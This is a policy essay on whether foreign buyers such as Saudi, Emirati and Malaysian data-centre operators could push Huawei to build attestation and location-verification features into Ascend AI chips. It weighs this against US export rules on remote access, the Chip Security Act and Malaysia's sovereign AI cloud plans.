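# Could foreign buyers push Huawei and other Chinese vendors to make verifiable AI chips?

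## The argument that foreign buyers could make Chinese chips verifiable

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the market outside China. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, makes a rival line called Ascend and has started to offer it abroad. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have proposed features that would let an outsider check where an exported chip is or how its owner uses it, but nearly all of that research concerns American chips. Foreign buyers might get similar features into Chinese chips by making them a condition of purchase.

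This could happen in Saudi Arabia. Advisor Perspectives (2025) carried a report in July that the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government body, was considering Huawei chips. One person described the talks as advanced, and the authority would not comment. Saudi Arabia also has an AI agreement with the United States. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Saudi and Emirati agreements as pairing Gulf money with American technology. It traces them partly to an export programme that pre-approves data-centre operators if they accept strict compliance measures.

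Suppose a state-linked operator in such a country runs Nvidia chips on American terms and would also like a few thousand Ascend chips, perhaps in case US policy changes. The operator has to reassure its US partner (the US government or an American supplier of chips, cloud services or AI models) that no barred company is renting time on the machines and that nobody has moved chips out of the building. A written promise is easy to make, so a report from the hardware that the partner could check remotely might be more convincing. If enough operators asked Huawei for hardware that can produce such reports, Huawei might build it.

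### The vendors and the features

Huawei launched its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018. The relevant models are the 910B, the 910C and the later 950 and 960 series. According to ChoZan's market overview *Huawei AI Chips*, the Chinese foundry SMIC makes the 910C on an enhanced 7-nanometre process, and the chip has about a third of the throughput of Nvidia's B200 in BF16, a number format common in AI work. Chinese companies compensate by linking more chips together. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* (2025) reported that Huawei had offered small batches of the older 910B to potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

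Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names two more, Biren and Moore Threads, and argues that Beijing has used American export controls to justify large investments in them. The reported approaches to Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers came from Huawei, so the argument is mostly about Huawei.

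Attestation is a signed report from a chip or server that lets someone elsewhere check its identity, software or state. The party that checks the report and decides whether to accept it is the verifier. Google already uses attestation to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Many multiplayer games use related hardware to stop cheating. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an operator could use attestation to show that a set of chips has stayed where it should be and has done only the work declared in advance. But they note that if someone uses the chips to search a computer system for weaknesses, the computation does not show whether that person means to repair the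 weaknesses or exploit them.

A governance feature is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) that lets someone verify or limit where the chip is or how its owner uses it. The simplest example is location verification, which checks that a chip is in or near the place where its owner says it is. CNAS distinguishes features that let a user make checkable claims from operating licences, which stop a chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a key. The difference matters a great deal to a foreign buyer, because a licence lets someone else shut off its chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a warning from the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even among allied nations. A government that buys from Huawei to depend less on Washington is unlikely to want Beijing to have that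 power. The argument is therefore much more plausible for features that only verify.

### Why Chinese-made chips are a gap

Export controls work only if officials can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect when someone diverts it through a third country, and stop barred companies from renting equivalent computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Governance features are one way to provide them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. But such a rule binds companies that export American technology and gives Huawei no reason to add such features.

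In January 2024, CNAS argued that a small number of allied countries controlled the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so only those countries would need to coordinate to put on-chip governance features into all of them. That reasoning does not cover Huawei chips made by a Chinese foundry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concedes that even under an international agreement, no mechanism would stop a country with its own chip production from deciding to make chips without the protections.

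The gap could also widen as American rules tighten. CSIS warns that buyers who dislike tracking features and US oversight may turn to suppliers whose chips come without them. It compares this with the second thoughts Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had about the F-35 fighter, partly because they worried about American control through its software. CSIS expects European and Israeli chipmakers to benefit, but by the same reasoning some customers would go to Huawei.

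### The five premises

The case that buyers could close part of this gap needs five things to be true:

1. Some buyers want Chinese AI chips and must also show US partners that their computing is safeguarded.
2. A Chinese chip with the right governance features would satisfy those partners.
3. The sales are worth enough for Chinese vendors to build the features.
4. Outsiders could believe what the chips report.
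5. Beijing would allow it.

The argument fails if any one of these premises fails. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 33%. They are not really independent, though. For example, Beijing's attitude would affect whether foreign engineers could examine a Huawei design, and so whether anyone abroad had reason to believe its reports.

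No published work appears to combine these five claims into one argument. The claims come from separate sources, most of which are about American chips.

Aarne and Petrie come closest to the claim about buyers. They note that the United States has extended chip restrictions to several countries for fear of diversion to China, and that many potential users there would want to attest that they are complying with their licence conditions. But these users have American chips and would be attesting to keep them. The argument depends on buyers who deal with both American and Chinese suppliers, which is a narrower group. Some customers may consider Huawei because they are tired of American conditions, and those who go there to escape American checks won't ask Huawei to add them. *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, blames licensing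 delays and uncertain access for sending foreign buyers towards other suppliers.

Whether the features would satisfy a US partner depends on what the partner objects to. Governance features can meet a safeguard requirement, which concerns what a system can prove, but not an origin requirement, which concerns who made it, because an attestation that correctly identifies a Huawei chip would only confirm the problem. There is some support for reading US policy in terms of safeguards. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, predicts that US-led technology coalitions will depend increasingly on verifiable assurance at every level, from chips to cloud services. But Chen, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported US Commerce Department guidance whose early wording amounted to an origin requirement, treating the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world"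 as a violation of export controls.

The idea of offering market access in return for governance features has a clearer history. CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments", under which the Commerce Department would promise American chip designers future access to export markets if they built a specified set of security features. The proposal was modelled on the advance purchase guarantees that governments have used to encourage vaccine development, with the advantage that it required no public money. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* applies similar reasoning to individual shipments, and would let exporters send more chips to less trusted destinations if the chips had a "High Security" certification. Petrie and colleagues add that governments can create demand as customers by requiring tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy. In the Huawei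 version, foreign buyers take the place of the Commerce Department. They have less to offer, because a data-centre operator can only place its own orders, whereas the Commerce Department can open or close exports to whole countries.

The size of the orders needed depends on the feature. CSIS estimates that for Nvidia, a firmware update enabling rapid location checks would cost under $1 million, and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers to check against would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Huawei's costs might differ, but it would not need many sales to justify spending on that scale. Protecting a chip from tampering by an owner with physical access would be harder. CNAS estimated that it would take leading firms 18 months to four years of technical work. Huawei may also have few chips to sell abroad. According to Advisor Perspectives, a senior Trump administration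 official put its 2025 output at 200,000 chips, against Chinese demand of more than a million, although the output figure left out a large stockpile of unfinished chips.

Buyers would find it harder to make the chips' verification credible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with American exports, acknowledges that most of its proposed checks rely to some degree on trust in the exporter or the chip's owner. For an Ascend chip the exporter is Huawei, which Washington strongly distrusts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that on-chip verification has severe, unsolved security problems for AI chips in general, and that researchers working alone on low budgets have broken leading manufacturers' protections. Huawei's secrecy adds to the problem. Chen found that the only public information about the Ascend chips came from outsiders who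 had taken them apart.

Two proposals would reduce how much a verifier has to trust the vendor. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which two rival blocs each make a security processor to the same specification, and the device locks if the processors give different outputs. Neither bloc could then exploit a back door without the other's help, though both would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Gomes, an adviser in the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) or Mercosur (the South American trade bloc). These authorities would verify compliance, handle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. He also wants an open standard for attestation that lets manufacturers keep their own engineering private. A Chinese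 vendor could in principle build to such a standard, and a Southeast Asian buyer might find an ASEAN verifier easier to accept than an American one. However, Gomes names Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD as the companies whose cooperation matters, and no Chinese vendor. A regional authority would also be checking reports from the same hardware, so it would still have to trust that hardware.

Beijing's consent has had the least attention, understandably, since CNAS and Gomes were thinking of other vendors. The most relevant episode suggests Beijing would refuse. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after claims that someone could use it to track users' locations or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that any back door existed. Still, Beijing could object to a foreign power's tracking features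 in China and also let Huawei sell such features to foreigners who ask for them. Huawei could include the features, or switch them on, only in chips sold abroad, and Beijing might see little to lose.

### What success would add without a treaty

Most plans to govern AI through its hardware eventually need governments to agree. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under someone's control. Its method for new chips depends on there being few suppliers: TSMC for almost all advanced chips, three firms for high-bandwidth memory, and ASML for the most advanced lithography machines. Its methods are weaker for chips already in unknown hands. Satellites can reliably find a data centre above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Huawei reportedly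 pursued an order in Malaysia for some 3,000 Ascend chips. Satellites could easily miss a site of that size, so a voluntary report from the chips would give outsiders information they might not otherwise get.

The argument matters for AI governance because, if customers could obtain verifiable Chinese chips through ordinary contracts, some of the chips a treaty is meant to cover could be verifiable before the United States and China had agreed on anything. Petrie and colleagues sketch a similar sequence for American hardware, in which commercial demand for security and pressure from export controls lead to working features, governments later require them for certain uses, and international agreements come last. Early deployments would expose flaws and build trust. Negotiators could later inspect a Chinese design that had already been used for some years in foreign data centres.

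Foreign purchases could lead only to what Aarne and Petrie call targeted deployment, on a subset of chips that causes particular concern, rather than comprehensive deployment on all new data-centre chips. Huawei sells most of its chips inside China, and those would stay as they are.

Aarne and Petrie also stress that verification cannot force anyone to comply, or even to submit to verification. That requires an outside penalty, such as a halt to further chip sales. The operator with both Nvidia and Ascend chips could lose its American supply. That threat holds only while the operator needs American chips, and it needs them less with every improvement in Ascend.

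## What buyers must prove to keep American chips and partners

An operator that still needs American chips must now comply with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It is an interim final rule, so it has bound companies since it took effect on 19 November 2026, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Because of an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" for what earlier rules called "artificial intelligence".

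The rule addresses a gap in the older controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they seemed free to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved from China to its neighbours, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. An October 2023 BIS rule had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China or Macau, but left unclear whether a rented chip was "for" the company renting it. The new rule requires a licence for such rentals above a certain amount of computing power.

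A foreign buyer can come under the rule because of where it is or because of whom it serves.

### Licences for five countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia has been in D:4, so a Saudi operator that wants both Nvidia and Ascend chips probably needs a licence for the Nvidia ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only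 preapproved companies, although BIS's own summary names only the five countries above.

In those five countries, a buyer does not need a licence if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports, for which BIS has published instructions. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia this way, while a Malaysian company needs a licence. Better safeguards would not exempt the Malaysian company, because the exclusion depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

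BIS decides on licence applications case by case. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will consider how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. An operator could describe its hardware safeguards in the application, and they might help, but both criteria concern its government.

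BIS also threatens governments directly. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from it or lower its status in the export control system. Foreign companies that take part in the evasion may be put on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. A trade ministry may therefore have the most to prove, and it could demand proof from every data centre in the country. If a ministry extended that demand to all AI chips, whoever made them, Huawei would have a much stronger reason to respond than if a single operator had asked. But nothing in BIS's summary pressures a ministry to go that far, since the rule covers chips under US control.

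### The control on who rents the chips

The other main control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch count that puts China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries in the group.

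Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of computing power in US export rules. To find it for one chip, take the number of operations per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold in H100 chips is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

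TechCrunch gave a rounder figure of about 750 for the H100 or the later H200. Either way, this is a small amount of computing by industry standards. Satellite images would probably miss a site with so few chips, and they could never show who was renting them.

Suppose a German company rents 700 H100 chips to a company in Beijing. They total about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. With 800 chips the total is about 12.6 million, and supplying chips for that purpose needs a licence. Splitting the 800 chips between two buildings doesn't avoid the requirement if the buildings are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. If a new chip has twice the TPP of an H100, about 380 are enough.

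The control can also apply long after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre later starts renting too much computing power to a Chinese company, the owner or operator must get BIS's permission, even though the chips have not moved. The rule still applies if the rental goes through an intermediary. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

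BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Asianet Newsable reports that the exception covers only systems used exclusively for recommendations, and not those that generate new content or include models that can. A data centre relying on the exception therefore has to know what its tenant is computing as well as who the tenant is. Hardware attestation could help most with this part of the rule, if it can confirm declared work as Petrie and colleagues suggested, but BIS asks for reporting instead.

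The rule could increase foreign demand for Ascend chips without creating any demand for *verifiable* Ascend chips. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator with both Nvidia and Ascend chips could easily do that by putting its Chinese customers on the Ascend chips and everyone else on the Nvidia chips. It would then need to show that the Chinese customers had no access to the Nvidia machines, and the evidence for that would come from those machines and the software that assigns work to them. Any increase in demand depends on Washington tolerating the Ascend chips, which its warning about them puts in doubt.

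The rule may also weaken some other alternatives to Nvidia. CSIS expected Israeli chipmakers to gain customers who disliked American conditions. But Holland & Knight notes that foundries now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", and designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized. Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption. Buyers that want a supplier outside Washington's control therefore have fewer options, which might help Huawei.

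### Customer records and the February deadline

The exporter's liability depends on what it knows, so proving compliance mostly means establishing what it could have known. BIS expects an exporter to obtain and keep records of the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are and who owns or controls them. The records should show whether any customer belongs, directly or indirectly, to someone in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead.

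According to National Law Review, the exporter must also tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission, and that the buyer must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. BIS can separately inform a company that a particular shipment carries an unacceptable risk and needs a licence.

In practice, a foreign operator first proves its compliance to its supplier, which has a lot to lose from a false answer and may ask for more than the rule requires. The answers can be hard to find. For example, a tenant registered in Singapore may belong to a Cayman Islands holding company whose parent is in Shenzhen, and the operator has to trace the ownership up to the ultimate parent.

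Data centres that were already providing a significant amount of computing power to companies covered by the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days.

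It is less clear how much of this will survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. BIS had also argued for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers from Congress. It now says that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been a violation since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS's announcement (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale read this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

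This uncertainty favors spending on customer records over new hardware features. Better records are useful under almost any version of the rule, and an operator worried about its past rentals will want them anyway. New hardware features take years to arrive and would be a bad investment if a court threw out the control, so an operator with a February deadline will hire lawyers and compliance staff instead.

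### The programme that rewarded safeguards

Until November 2026, a foreign data centre could, at least on paper, earn easier access to American chips by proving that it was well protected. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, an October 2024 rule, created a programme for data centres in specified countries. BIS would examine an operator once and, if satisfied, allow exporters to send it advanced chips and other controlled equipment quickly and reliably.

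Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, in its examination, BIS could ask for detailed information about an operator's customers, technology security guardrails and compliance procedures. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". The wider validated end-user framework, which already existed for other goods, requires companies to allow on-site checks by US officials.

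BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, then changed the programme. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), approved operators would have to meet baseline security obligations by 15 January 2026. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and, according to Holland & Knight, also removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorization.

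This removed the closest thing in US rules to the bargain that the argument depends on. The data-centre programme gave operators access to chips in return for safeguards, so they would have had an obvious reason to want hardware that could prove its claims. CNAS had proposed a similar bargain for chip designers. The exception for preapproved companies in the Emirates suggests that Washington still favours preapproval, but now negotiates it country by country. An ordinary operator in Thailand has no such agreement. It can apply for a licence, but it can't know in advance how much credit BIS will give it for going beyond the minimum.

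The programme would have done little for Huawei directly. BIS was judging whether an operator could safely receive American equipment, and a site with Ascend chips might have looked worse to it, however good the chips' attestation was. But a Chinese vendor could at least have used a standing list of security requirements as a guide to what to build.

### Three kinds of proof

A buyer can support a claim about its chips with paperwork, a physical inspection or a report from the chip itself. Each kind of evidence is good at showing different things.

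Paperwork includes customer lists, ownership records, contracts and promises about future use. It is the only one of the three that can show whether a customer's ultimate parent is in China or another listed country, which is the main question in the November rule, because a chip can't detect who owns the company using it. But the operator or its customer writes most of the paperwork, and either may lie or be deceived. It also describes only the day it was filled in, whereas the rule covers changes in use for as long as the chips are running.

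An inspector can walk through a data centre, count the servers and compare serial numbers with the shipping records. A match is strong evidence that nobody has removed the chips, if the inspector can get in and look at enough of them. It provides almost no evidence about who is using the chips remotely, because a rack looks the same whether the customer is a bank in Kuala Lumpur or an AI developer in Hangzhou. Inspections are also occasional, so an operator with some warning could borrow chips to fill empty racks, unless the inspector checked each chip's identity.

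A report from the chip could fill some of these gaps. Location verification could give frequent evidence that a chip was still in the right area, without anyone travelling there. Attestation could show which software was running and, with the right design, how much computing power each tenant account had used. Under a rule with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, a supplier or regulator could use that last figure to check the operator's arithmetic. The hardware would make the operator's records harder to falsify, but someone would still need records to connect each tenant account to a company and the company to its parent.

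No US rule in force appears to require reports from the chip itself. BIS's summary of the November rule lists licences, customer checks and reports filed by exporters, but not attestation or location verification. A January 2026 rule on exports to China takes a similar approach. Its conditions, printed in the Federal Register (2026), include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States, and rigorous customer checks by the recipient to prevent unauthorised remote access. A buyer that reads the published rules will conclude that it needs a good compliance department. BIS might still require hardware reports as a condition of an individual licence, but outsiders would not necessarily know, because licences are usually confidential.

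This is a problem for the first premise. Many buyers must show US partners that their computing is safeguarded, and the November rule has made that duty wider and more urgent. But they can currently meet it with documents about their customers. Since this doesn't require governance features in their American chips, they have little reason to demand them in Chinese ones.

### What American companies ask for

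The US partner may also be a company. BIS now requires American chip suppliers to ask for customer records, which they also do to avoid penalties. A cloud company that leases part of a foreign data centre also worries that its own customers' data might leak.

An AI developer has the most to protect, because anyone who copies its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model without the developer. The Diffusion Rule introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the November rule removed it. The developer now has more freedom to decide what security a foreign site must have, and it will normally set those terms in a private contract.

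Attestation suits this relationship better than it suits BIS's rule. Before releasing the key to decrypt its weights, a developer could require each server to prove that it was genuine and running approved software. If the report was wrong, the developer could withhold the key without needing a government to enforce anything. Protecting its own property is also a more dependable motive than helping to police exports. But the developer needs this assurance only from the chips that run its model. If those are Nvidia chips, the operator has no reason to ask Huawei for the same thing. For the demand to reach Huawei, an American developer would have to want to run its model on Ascend chips, which would cause it more serious problems with Washington than the lack of an attestation report.

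### The Chip Security Act

The rules could change if Congress passes the Chip Security Act. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on chips before export. A licence holder would have to tell BIS if it received credible information that a chip was not at its declared location, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also study whether to require more security mechanisms later.

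A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, and a July report said that it would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so smaller measures are often added to it, but they can be dropped when the two chambers negotiate the final text. Under the original timetable, if the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement for chip reports would take effect in about June 2027.

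Nvidia has been the most prominent critic of building controls into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that back doors and kill switches would create weaknesses that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed.

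Supporters of the bill reply that it requires location verification, which does not need a kill switch. A chip can send a short signed message to a trusted server, and the server can estimate how far away the chip is from how long the reply takes. The chip doesn't have to reveal customer data or accept a shutdown command. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. If customers can safely install such software, it is harder to argue that a location check is inherently dangerous.

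The objection still has some merit. Any new function that communicates with the outside adds code that may contain mistakes, and a compulsory program that the customer can't remove is different from an optional one that the customer controls. The planned study of further mechanisms also gives foreign buyers a reason to wonder what will come next. But Reber's argument is much stronger against remote disabling than against a signed message about location. CSIS also estimates that location checks would cost Nvidia little, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

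Foreign buyers may care more about the political effect than the technical risk. A government already worried about depending on Washington may not care whether a feature reports a chip's location or shuts the chip down, since both would be there because of American law.

The Act could still encourage demand for verifiable Ascend chips. Operators in the Gulf and Southeast Asia would get used to running location checks on their American chips, and would have the servers and staff to handle the results. Extending those checks to Ascend chips would then cost them less than starting from nothing. A US partner that received reports on only the American chips in a data centre might also begin to ask about the Ascend chips there.

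## Buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe

The first premise holds only if some buyers want Chinese AI chips and also have a US partner to satisfy. Malaysia is the closest match, because its government has considered Ascend chips for a national project while its data-centre industry depends on Nvidia. The Gulf states have more to lose than Malaysia by upsetting Washington. The European Union is moving towards excluding Chinese suppliers, and Egypt has less American computing to protect.

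### The Gulf states

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the limit at 35,000 GB300 chips, though it is unclear whether that applies to each company or to both combined. He estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 7% of one.

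The approval depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what to build. A Chinese vendor also can't design a product to meet terms it hasn't seen. The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether Gulf operators already collect reports from their chips. If they do, they might want the same from an Ascend server. But if the terms require only guards, audits and customer lists, an operator could extend those to Ascend chips without asking Huawei for anything.

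In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates to group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The country had been in groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missile technology. Ata reported in *Major US boost for UAE* that no other Arab country had A:5 status. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister, attributed the move to the country's system of export controls and compliance.

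AI chips are a partial exception to the new status. BIS kept the licence requirement for them and exempted a list of approved buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. Unless they have become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. This condition is odd given that the UAE has just joined a group of trusted partners, and better hardware would not help the companies meet it. As with the exclusion for American-owned data centres in Malaysia, the rule depends more on a buyer's nationality than on what can be verified with its chips.

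Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. For the wider licence exception that came with A:5 status, BIS says it will consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it does not ask for hardware reports. The end-use rules still apply after approval, so if G42 rented more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company, the November 2026 control on remote access would apply.

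An Emirati company that is not on the approved list needs a licence, as it did before the November rule. BIS kept this requirement in July, with the exemptions above, and its November text adds five countries in Southeast Asia and South America "in addition to the current license requirements". Law firms disagree about whether the Emirati requirement is new. Holland & Knight list it as new, with an exception for preapproved companies, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists only the five countries. Holland & Knight probably treat it as new because the legal text changed. For the most powerful chips, the July requirement relied on a worldwide licence rule that BIS was enforcing only in some places. The November rule rescinded that worldwide rule, so BIS would have had to write out the Emirati requirement separately.

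The Emirates therefore have unusually good access to American chips and a great deal to lose. Ata reports that they have committed to preventing the diversion of American technology and to matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. Huawei reportedly offered 910B chips there, but the offer does not show that any Emirati buyer wanted them. A company in G42's position would be taking a large risk to get a few thousand older processors.

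Saudi Arabia has a better reason to keep a second supplier, because the July rule gave it nothing. But the report that its data authority was considering Huawei dates from July 2025, four months before Washington authorised the sale to HUMAIN, which may have reduced Saudi interest in Huawei. Some Gulf deals may also rule out Chinese equipment altogether, in which case no form of proof would help.

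### Malaysia's sovereign cloud

In May 2025, Malaysia first announced a plan to use Ascend chips. Lim (2025) reported in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* that Teo Nie Ching, a deputy communications minister, had launched a national AI programme that would run on them. Press reports put the plan at 3,000 units by 2026. The announcement came less than a week after the US guidance warning that using Ascend chips could violate export controls. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of Teo's speech the next day and presented them as a reason to repeal the Diffusion Rule.

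Teo's office then withdrew the remarks about Huawei. Huawei told *Fortune* that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. The claim about 3,000 chips is therefore evidence of a plan at most.

Washington had by then softened its guidance by removing the words "anywhere in the world", but Beijing still objected. Lim reports that China's commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for any organisation or individual that helped implement the US measures. A Malaysian buyer could therefore offend Washington by ordering Ascend chips, and might offend Beijing by citing American rules as its reason for refusing them.

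The idea came up again in September 2026. Malaysia's government was seriously evaluating Huawei hardware as the backbone of a RM2 billion (about US$490 million) sovereign AI cloud, according to *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. A sovereign cloud is a set of data centres that a government keeps under its own law and control. Huawei's newer 950 series was still in limited production, so Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C, which Washington had specifically warned about. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. If the plan went ahead, Malaysia would be the first government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI accelerators over American ones.

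This is the strongest evidence that the right kind of buyer exists, although it comes from unnamed people. One of them said the government regarded the decision as purely commercial. If so, price and delivery dates would probably matter more than whether the chips were verifiable.

On 18 November, Malaysia and the United States announced they would cooperate on the same project. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reported that Washington had offered US$50 million in support, roughly a tenth of the budget, and that American technology companies might take part. The infrastructure and data would stay in Malaysia, under Malaysian law and in the country's "possession, custody and control". Malaysia's communications regulator stressed that the country would still decide the cloud's design, procurement and operation, so the announcement left open which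 chips Malaysia would buy.

Washington responded publicly by competing with Huawei for the project, offering Malaysia money and American suppliers. This suggests that safeguards were not its main concern. It could have asked how Malaysia would secure the Ascend chips and who would be allowed to use them, though it may have raised safeguards in private.

### The halt in Nvidia shipments

The November rule took effect the day after the joint announcement. Within a week, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips*, Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers. Shares in YTL Power, which runs an Nvidia-based data centre in the state of Johor, fell by 10.4% during trading on 26 November. Regional cloud executives complained that US officials had not explained how to apply for a licence.

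BIS's 90-day deadline for obtaining a licence covers only operators already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese or other restricted companies, although the article says it covered all operators. An operator with no such customers can keep running the chips it has without a licence, but it needs one for its next delivery.

The large American cloud companies could still get chips under the exclusion for US-owned buyers. The halt therefore affected independent Malaysian and regional operators, who now have the strongest commercial reason to consider Ascend chips. But these operators are also applying to Washington for licences. One that orders from Huawei while BIS is considering its application could hurt its chances, so it may wait for a decision.

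Malaysia's ministers responded by promising to cooperate. "We will comply", the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in an interview on 25 November, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia had approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. The whole sovereign cloud budget is less than 2% of that RM123.5 billion. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the American restrictions could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, which assumes six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

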